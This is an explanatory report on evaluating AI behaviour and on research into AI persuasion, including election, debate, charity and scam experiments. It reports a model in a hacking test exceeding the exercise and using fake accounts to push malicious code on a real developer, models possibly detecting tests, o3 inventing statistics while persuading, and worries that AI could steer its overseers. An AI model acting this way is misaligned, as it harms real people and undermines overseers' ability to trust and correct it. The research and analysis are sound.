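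Repeating a test also shows how often a behaviour occurs. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the same hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

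Nine of 43 runs is 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that exercise was probably between about 11 and 35 per cent. Nobody could get a comparable figure for how often a particular employee would break the rules under identical conditions.

Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run and researchers see no misbehaviour in *n* runs. The highest rate that they can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence comes from

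$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model misbehaves in none of 43 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 7 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without misbehaviour. Even at one in a million, a model that had a hundred million conversations a day would misbehave about a hundred times daily.

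The runs also have to resemble real use, and some models detect when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have detected the test. These explanations predict different behaviour outside a test, and repeating the same exercise would not show which is right.

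Developers also have a nearly complete record of what their models did in testing, but they have to know which parts to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later realised it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from months earlier. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no other incidents as serious.

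No employer has a record of its staff like Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts of its models. But no group of people could read that many, so Anthropic's knowledge of what its models had done depended partly on one of those models reading the transcripts correctly.

### Who benefits from this access?

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic used tests, monitoring and other evidence to argue that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals. METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

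The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it left out of the public version.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' doubts are still hard to dismiss, because the report lists similar limitations, namely that the models may have hidden abilities and that their behaviour could change suddenly as they grow. If a model is considered safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason weakens as models become more capable.

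Developers' access to a model makes up for their poor intuition about it in most everyday matters. A company doesn't need to intuit whether its chatbot can do tax returns if it can test the chatbot on ten thousand of them. Access helps much less with behaviour that is rare, appears only outside tests, or depends on abilities that nobody has thought to look for. An AI system that understood people well would also be most dangerous in these cases.

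Researchers outside AI companies have less access, but some can still do useful work. AISI was able to run Mythos 5 many times, and inneratom-ai was able to examine 23 models because their developers had released them openly. The most capable models have not been released openly, so outside researchers can study their inner workings only if the company agrees.

Ordinary users can't look inside a chatbot, but they can test it by asking the same question in several new conversations, or by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the advice changes. This can expose an unreliable answer, though a chatbot that is consistently wrong will pass. Most people won't do this for every question, and what they learn may be out of date after the next update. Users would benefit more if developers shared the results of their own tests, such as how often the chatbot makes a mistake on a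 tax return like the user's.

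## Do AI systems persuade people better than other people do?

In typed conversations about politics, AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do, which makes people's poor understanding of these systems matter more. Much of the AI advantage seems to come from writing more in less time, and most of the effect on people's views fades within months. There is little evidence so far that AI has changed many people's political views outside experiments, although some of the most harmful uses would be hard to detect.

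### Parity in 2025

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders came out roughly even. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to a common measure, roughly

$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}$$

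The effect size *g* is the difference between the average outcomes for AI and human persuaders, divided by the standard deviation *s*, which measures how much individuals vary. The combined value of *g* was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, AI's lead would be half a point.

The average combines results that differed by much more than chance would explain. The technology tested was also mostly old. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message, so the AI could not respond to objections.

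Hölbling and colleagues also analysed the effects of model, topic and format together, and found that AI did better in conversations than in one-off messages. But in the same analysis, GPT-3 models came out as more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. Twelve results are probably too few to separate these effects, as the researchers warn.

Later in 2025, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues) tested conversations with AI models during real election campaigns. The study randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. AIhub, a site that covers AI research, reports that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and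 2020 elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the election experiments. But an advert is easy to outperform, since it is short and can't answer questions. The experiments did not show whether a human campaigner with the same amount of time would have been as persuasive.

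### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people or AIs tried to persuade 6,923 participants across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for the position. Nobody told them which it was. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

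The human persuaders came from four groups:

- The *random laypeople* were 132 workers from Prolific, the website for online studies.
- The *tournament winners* were the best 87 of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed over three weeks to change people's minds.
- The 56 *elite debaters* had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research.
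- The 19 *professional canvassers* worked for a British fundraising firm. Half of them had held around 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

The best performers in each of the last three groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them (points) |
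|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The first two experiments involved 275 human persuaders, and after allowing for chance, none appeared more persuasive than the average AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are no longer the most capable available.

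Some of the conditions favoured the AI. Professional canvassers usually talk to people, but here they had to type. The website also stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Every persuader was a stranger to the listener, so the results don't show that AI would do better than a friend or a family doctor.

Another objection is that the humans may have used the wrong approach, since the researchers had told the AI to rely on information. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and 6 points less persuasive than the AI's.

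### Holding AI to human speed

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said at any point in it.

After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. (The second figure is higher than the one in the table because it uses only the AI's conversations from the first experiment.)

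Hackenburg and colleagues also tried handicapping the AI. In the first experiment, the AI had averaged 294 words a message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Over six messages, that is about 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from a debater.

The researchers now made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for an average of 51 words. Models don't keep to word limits reliably, so the team adjusted the target every day. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment, its target for the second half would have been 42.

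With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated zero points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). So its advantage had depended on how much it could write in the time available, and there is no sign that it argued better word for word. The slowed AI's performance was still impressive, because it matched some of the world's best debaters after they had spent hours studying its methods. But the result is little comfort in practice, because a political campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down.

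### Do more claims persuade, even when they are false?

The handicap changed several things at once, so it can't show by itself why the longer, faster messages worked. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main reason is *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They used an automated system to identify the claims and check them against the web. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

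Across 13 groups of conversations with humans and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The analysis used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim counts for less than the one before, and going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

The researchers then asked whether it still mattered that the persuader was an AI once they had allowed for the number of claims. In simplified form, their model was

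$$\text{attitude afterwards} = \beta \log(\text{claims}) + \gamma\,(\text{human}) + \text{other factors}$$

Here "human" is 1 for a human persuader and 0 for an AI, and the other factors include the participant's original attitude. If AI had some further advantage, γ would be clearly negative, but it was close to zero whether or not the researchers included the slowed AI.

Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only about half as much.

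But nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, and one comparison doesn't fit well. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters probably made up for this in some other way, such as by choosing better arguments.

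False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A conversation that moves someone by 13 points could therefore leave them better informed or badly misled, and they would have trouble telling which. Checking a few of the claims would protect them better than relying on how honest the chatbot seems.

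### Real money for charity

People may report a new opinion without acting on it. Earlier research found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each of 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation.

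Some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Others talked with one of 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group had an unrelated conversation with an AI.

Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, as the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers.

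This is better evidence than a change on a rating scale, but the stakes were tiny. Someone who readily gives away a pound they have just received might refuse to set up a monthly payment from their own account.

### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 the same month, about four and a half months after that experiment, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

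Two points is a small change, but it is a large effect to remain ten months after a 15-minute conversation. Its persistence also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. An election campaign would still lose most of the benefit unless the conversation took place shortly before the vote. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

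### A week of friendly messages

Supplying many facts can't explain every case in which AI has outdone people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studied scams in which a criminal poses as a friend or romantic partner for weeks and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. The researchers simulated the friendly stage by having 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two strangers for a week. The volunteers didn't know that one of the strangers was an AI.

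The AI ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was instructed to write only 10 to 30 words at a time. Its software added small typing errors and delays, kept it offline at night and sometimes restarted the conversation after a long silence. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded 46 per cent of the time and the human partners 18 per cent. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more. One called it "a very good listener", and several sent it most of their messages.

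The human partners were recruited from a university and had received six hours of training, but *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) presented the result as a victory over real scammers. The percentages also correspond to only ten and four people. The AI recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so the results may partly reflect that some volunteers had more use for the productivity app.

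The study is too small to show how much better AI is at this, but it suggests another advantage. An AI can reply attentively at any time of day and never gets bored. A person handling many such conversations at once, as real scammers do, would find it hard to keep that up for weeks.

### Why is it hard to find these effects in the real world?

If AI is very persuasive, its influence should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, but Democrats did about four points better than their polls in key races. Tadepalli also points to the covert propaganda campaigns from Russia, China and Iran that OpenAI has reported. None of the five in OpenAI's first report had gained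 a real audience, and many had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Like any other advert, one made by AI has none of the advantages of a conversation. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts.

One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of them replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that reply rate, texting 100,000 people would produce 1,700 replies. Even if the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten of those who replied, which would be an extraordinary success, the campaign would gain 170 votes.

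Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues, in general terms, that the hard part of persuasion is getting someone's attention, which experiments avoid by paying people to take part. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is useful, but much smaller than one might expect given that the arguments themselves cost almost nothing. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also concludes that AI's lead over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab.

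The argument about attention doesn't account for the hundreds of millions of people who already talk with chatbots every week. A company that wanted to influence them would not have to get their attention first, because it could have its chatbot slip arguments into conversations they had started for other reasons.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared secret and open persuasion by chatbots in a study of 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no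 question about the policy.

This is the best evidence that experiments like those by Hackenburg and colleagues overstate the political danger. The open conversation worked about as well as earlier research would suggest, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the weak result for secret persuasion. One likely reason is that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so it would have had few chances to argue. If so, secret persuasion might work better on subjects people often bring up, such as their health or what to buy. And even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election if a company used secret persuasion on most voters.

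### Hidden uses and important targets

One good reply to the sceptics is that successful covert influence would be hard to observe. OpenAI can report only the propaganda campaigns it catches, and it is less likely to catch one that looks like ordinary people talking. This doesn't show that successful campaigns exist. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion.

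There is direct evidence of hidden AI use in fraud. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to do the work. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. The people being scammed would have had no reason to think that AI was involved, and no opinion poll would pick up the effects.

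But no interviewee described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and the bosses kept the final stage, when the victim hands over the money, for their most skilled people. The bosses apparently did not trust AI to read a hesitant victim's emotions and improvise. So these interviews are evidence that AI helps human manipulators, but not that it outperforms them.

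The other reply is that moving a million voters by one point is difficult, and an AI system might gain more by influencing one head of government or the person responsible for supervising it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful future system could influence such a person through several channels, including their allies, their constituents and what they see on social media. Even a target who refused to use AI might not be able to avoid this influence.

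Low reply rates do little to protect officials who use AI for much of the working day, because they already pay attention to it. But unlike the volunteers in these experiments, officials have advisers who can check facts and rivals who are eager to point out mistakes. That protection would be weaker if the advisers and rivals all consulted the same AI system.

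## Does AI persuasion depend on understanding the listener?

The number of claims an AI makes seems to account for most of its lead over expert persuaders, and a model can make claims without knowing what its listener believes. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models also use an understanding of the listener. It introduced MindGames, a task in which saying more doesn't help. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very badly when the listener was a program that shared its views only if asked. When the listener was a person, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders while asking fewer questions. In the largest study of AI persuasion, giving models personal information about their listeners also made little difference.

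### A game in which saying too much loses

In MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, each proposal affects the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five and counts the others as zero.

The table simplifies an example from the 2026 follow-up by Moore and colleagues. The target likes safety, speed and trust equally, so a proposal gains a point for each one it increases and loses a point for each one it decreases. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A.

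| | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at first | After the right two facts | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe. Revealing only A's advantage produces a tie between A and C, and a target that keeps its earlier choice in a tie will stay with C. A persuader who reveals everything also loses, because the target then learns about B's two advantages and chooses B.

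Revealing facts at random rarely works. If a persuader picks *n* of the nine facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first part is the chance of avoiding both facts about B, and the part in square brackets is the chance of then hitting both useful facts. The result is highest, at 7.5 per cent, with six facts.

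### Three kinds of listener

Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target:

- The *rational bot* chose whichever proposal scored highest on the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully and believed any fact it heard, but it never volunteered anything and ignored every other kind of argument.
- *Role-players* were people who received a set of values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values.
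- *People with their own views* first answered a survey about what they wanted. A persuader could also try to change what they wanted.

In some games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In others, the persuader had to ask or guess. The table shows the percentage of games that persuaders won, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Hidden: people | Hidden: o3 | Visible: people | Visible: o3 |
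|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29 (202) | 6 (about 200) | 22 (199) | 65 (about 200) |
| Role-players | 34 (44) | 51 (43) | 35 (62) | 66 (35) |
| People with their own views | 37 (57) | 43 (23) | 54 (48) | 94 (18) |

When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, persuading it required planning theory of mind, which meant finding out what the bot knew and wanted, working out which facts would change its choice, and revealing only those. In this condition, o3 did no better than a persuader revealing facts at random. When o3 could see the bot's knowledge and values, it won almost three times as often as people did.

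People found the game hard too. Of the 124 people who tried to persuade the bot, some never won and others won every time. Seeing the bot's mental states didn't improve their average. Moore and colleagues suspect that many struggled with the instructions. The human scores therefore probably understate what people can do once they understand the task.

### Better at using answers than at getting them

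When the bot's mind was hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while the model asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. In one game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and raising public trust, both of which the bot disliked. o3 repeated the argument twice before checking whether the bot saw these effects as advantages.

Moore and colleagues think that people have a causal model of the target and that o3 relies on associations between situations and the arguments that tend to work in them. They also list more ordinary explanations. Perhaps o3 had trouble planning over several messages or keeping track of what it had learned, and the bot's unhelpful replies were unlike normal conversation. In a check of 74 messages, the software that interpreted them for the bot also missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact.

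The 2025 study suggests that planning was at least part of the problem. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, won about 20 per cent of games against the bot when the bot's mind was hidden. A hint that it might ask about the target's preferences didn't help. But the model won 60 per cent after seeing an example of a well-played game, and 80 per cent when it had to choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact.

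Each of those percentages comes from only 20 games, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously. An example game is very unlikely to have taught o1-preview how minds work, so the model probably already had much of the necessary ability but didn't collect the information it needed. A company could fix that with fairly simple software that makes a model ask questions before it argues. It would still need a capable model, because models without reasoning asked more questions under the same conditions but didn't win more often.

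### Persuading people without asking

With human targets, o3 did well while asking few questions. When it couldn't see what the target knew and wanted, it averaged 0.4 questions per game with role-players and 0.6 with people who held their own views, compared with 1.6 and 1.3 for human persuaders. It won slightly more often than the human persuaders, though the difference could be chance. When it could see that information, its lead was statistically significant with both groups.

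One reason is that people volunteer information. Someone who asks which proposal is best for the environment has told the persuader that they care about the environment. But this can't be the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after receiving the same facts as each human target. In the role-playing games with hidden minds, those facts would have persuaded the bot only 2 per cent of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

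Judged by the full facts, the role-players' choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and were better in 19 per cent of games, so they weren't simply making mistakes. Some may have broken ties in the persuader's favour, which the bot never did. People with their own views could also be open to arguments about what they should value.

The model also made up details. The ocean energy scenario listed each proposal's effects only as increases, decreases or no change, but o3 told one target that its preferred proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 per cent and coastal incomes by about 12 per cent. The target chose that proposal.

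Moore and colleagues suspect that o3 succeeded by flooding conversations with information. It revealed more facts than human persuaders in every experiment, but the number of different facts a persuader revealed didn't predict success with human targets. Among role-players, longer messages were associated with less success. The analysis counted only the nine facts in the game, so it would have missed invented details like the biodiversity figure. These experiments show that o3 persuaded people without the planning needed to persuade the bot, but they don't establish how.

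The comparisons with human targets also rest on few games, because the researchers left out every game in which the target's initial choice didn't match their assigned or stated values. Among people with their own views, this removed 72 to 78 per cent of o3's completed games and 45 to 52 per cent of the human persuaders'. o3's 94 per cent success rate comes from winning 17 of 18 games.

Targets made that initial choice before the first message, so persuaders couldn't have influenced it, but the remaining targets may still be unusual. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3 kept its lead where it could see the target's mental state. Among people with their own views, it also gained a significant lead where it couldn't. But there was no longer clear evidence that seeing these people's mental states helped o3. The evidence that it can use this information comes mainly from the bot.

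### How much does personal information help?

MindGames gave o3 exactly the information it needed about the target. A company or campaign usually has facts that are less useful, such as someone's age or political party. *Personalisation* means fitting a message to facts like these.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing about the listener helps AI persuade. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Without personal information about the listener, the models moved people by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

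| Change | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o with different final training | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The personal information included the listener's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Some versions added nine other details, such as age, party and how much the issue mattered to them. Hackenburg and his co-authors tried putting this information in the model's instructions, training the model with it and using it to choose between replies. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than one point.

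Two strategies that depend on the listener's views were also less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One told the model to draw out the person's opinions before arguing, and the other told it to appeal to the person's moral values. Asking questions may have taken time the model could have spent presenting evidence.

But some of the gains did come from predicting listeners. The software that chose between replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. It considered at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. The adversaries trained on human choices worked in a similar way. (The benefit was smaller for leading commercial models, at about 0.6 points.)

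Paying attention to the listener may still have helped the models in the study persuade people, because even a model without personal information could read and respond to what the person wrote during the conversation. The 0.4 points measure the value of knowing things about someone in advance, and that value is likely to be smaller if the person explains their views anyway.

### Why have other studies found larger benefits?

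There is still little research on this question. Only one of the studies that Hölbling and colleagues reviewed explicitly used personalisation. Hackenburg's team found that personalisation works much less well than some well-known experiments seem to show, but most of those experiments measured something different.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes. Some opponents could see six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of bringing the participant closer to its side were 81 per cent higher than those of a human opponent without them. GPT-4 without the facts did about as well as people, and the facts didn't help human opponents.

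The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error (*Author Correction*), and the difference was no longer significant. The estimated benefit is still large, with odds 49 per cent higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher. The true benefit could therefore be as small as the one Hackenburg's team measured.

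If the benefit really was larger, the format of the debates could explain it. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each of three stages. It could not present many facts, so choosing an argument that suited the opponent may have mattered more. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in writing style between the versions with and without personal information, and suspect that the information affected which issues GPT-4 raised.

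*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies of written messages, with 1,788 participants. In one, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". People who scored higher on extraversion tended to prefer the first. Adverts tailored to openness to experience showed a similar pattern, but those tailored to agreeableness did not. Telling people that an AI had tailored the adverts to different personalities didn't noticeably weaken the effects.

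People can prefer an advert without being persuaded by it. When each participant saw only one iPhone advert, those whose personality it matched rated it as more effective, but they weren't willing to pay significantly more for the phone. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. These ratings didn't measure whether the adverts changed anyone's opinions. In a charity experiment described in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI's personality affected how trustworthy and competent it seemed but not how much people gave.

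Matz's team also mostly compared messages written for opposite kinds of people. This can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because a badly matched message may do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared matched, mismatched and generic messages in two studies of AI-written donation appeals. Mismatched appeals consistently did worse than generic ones. Matched appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two studies.

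### Would richer information change the result?

Supporters of personalisation can reply that most experiments used the wrong information about the listener. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's age or opinions should help only if those things matter to the person psychologically. They recommend using personality or moral values instead. Hackenburg and Margetts, who had found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic details, answer in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that such details strongly influence political attitudes and are the information real campaigns have. But they agree that richer data or better models might produce a benefit.

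Personality would also be less useful in practice than in the experiments by Matz's team, who measured it with questionnaires. A chatbot would usually have to infer it from conversation, and models often get personality wrong. A message tailored to the wrong personality could work worse than a generic one.

A chatbot with a long memory might not need personality scores, because it could have a record of which arguments someone had rejected and what they were worried about last week. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask a model for advice every day for five days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations, some used one with their answers to an initial survey, and others used one without personalisation. Several changes in how people interacted with AI came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, but people with personalised models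 did differ from those without in how they sought advice and shared information.

That matters for persuasion because what people share determines what a model can learn about them. But the study was about advice, and five days is short when someone might use the same assistant for years. Researchers are also testing information that people don't choose to share. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies persuasion that adapts to a listener's physiological signals without telling them. It measures attitude change separately from how persuasive people find the AI, which should make its results easier to interpret than ratings of adverts.

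### When does a model of the listener matter?

In the political conversations, an extra fact rarely did much harm. If a listener didn't care about one argument for a policy, the model could move on to another. But in MindGames an extra fact can make the model lose, and some commercial conversations are similar. Suppose a phone company wants a customer to switch from her current contract to a more expensive one, but a third contract would suit her better than either. The company's chatbot has to find out what she cares about and mention the advantages of the expensive contract that appeal to her, without revealing facts that would draw her attention to the third.

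A chatbot that had helped this customer for a year might already know what she wanted and which contracts she had heard about. That would put it in much the same position as o3 when o3 could see the bot's preferences and knowledge. She would be harder to steer than the bot because she could look up the other contracts herself. But o3's 65 per cent success rate suggests that a model with this information can be good at choosing what to reveal.

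Models may not stay weak at getting information about the listener. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a design for persuasive agents that infer a listener's intentions, desires and beliefs from the conversation and use them to choose a strategy. o3 dates from April 2025, and the later GPT-5 was better than people at planting false beliefs by controlling what simulated characters saw. That task didn't require asking anyone questions, so the result isn't direct evidence that newer models would beat the bot.

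A high score on a persuasion test doesn't show that an AI system understands its listeners, and a system that understands them poorly can still do harm. When Hackenburg's team told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Restricting access to personal data would do little to prevent this, since a model can make the same inaccurate claims to everyone. Such restrictions would be more useful against a chatbot that needed to know about a customer to decide what to leave out, though many customers would tell it what they wanted without being asked.

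## Does skill with people arrive before other AI abilities?

AI already persuades better than champion debaters in typed conversations, so skill with people could be one of the first areas where it passes human experts. The *arrival-order hypothesis* is that AI will pass skilled humans at modelling and influencing people before it passes them at science, engineering or strategy. If so, AI systems could learn to steer their overseers before they can help them much with technical problems, such as checking whether a model is safe. The evidence from 2026 supports the hypothesis only for short text conversations, and AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in most dealings with people.

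### What exactly has to come first?

The hypothesis needs a common standard, because it would be unfair to compare AI with ordinary people at persuasion and with professors at mathematics. Let $T_d(q)$ be the first date on which an AI system does better at task *d* than *q* per cent of the people who do it for a living. The hypothesis is then that

$$T_{\text{people}}(q) < T_d(q)$$

for science, engineering and strategy, with the same *q* on both sides. Nobody has measured these dates properly, and strategy barely has an agreed test.

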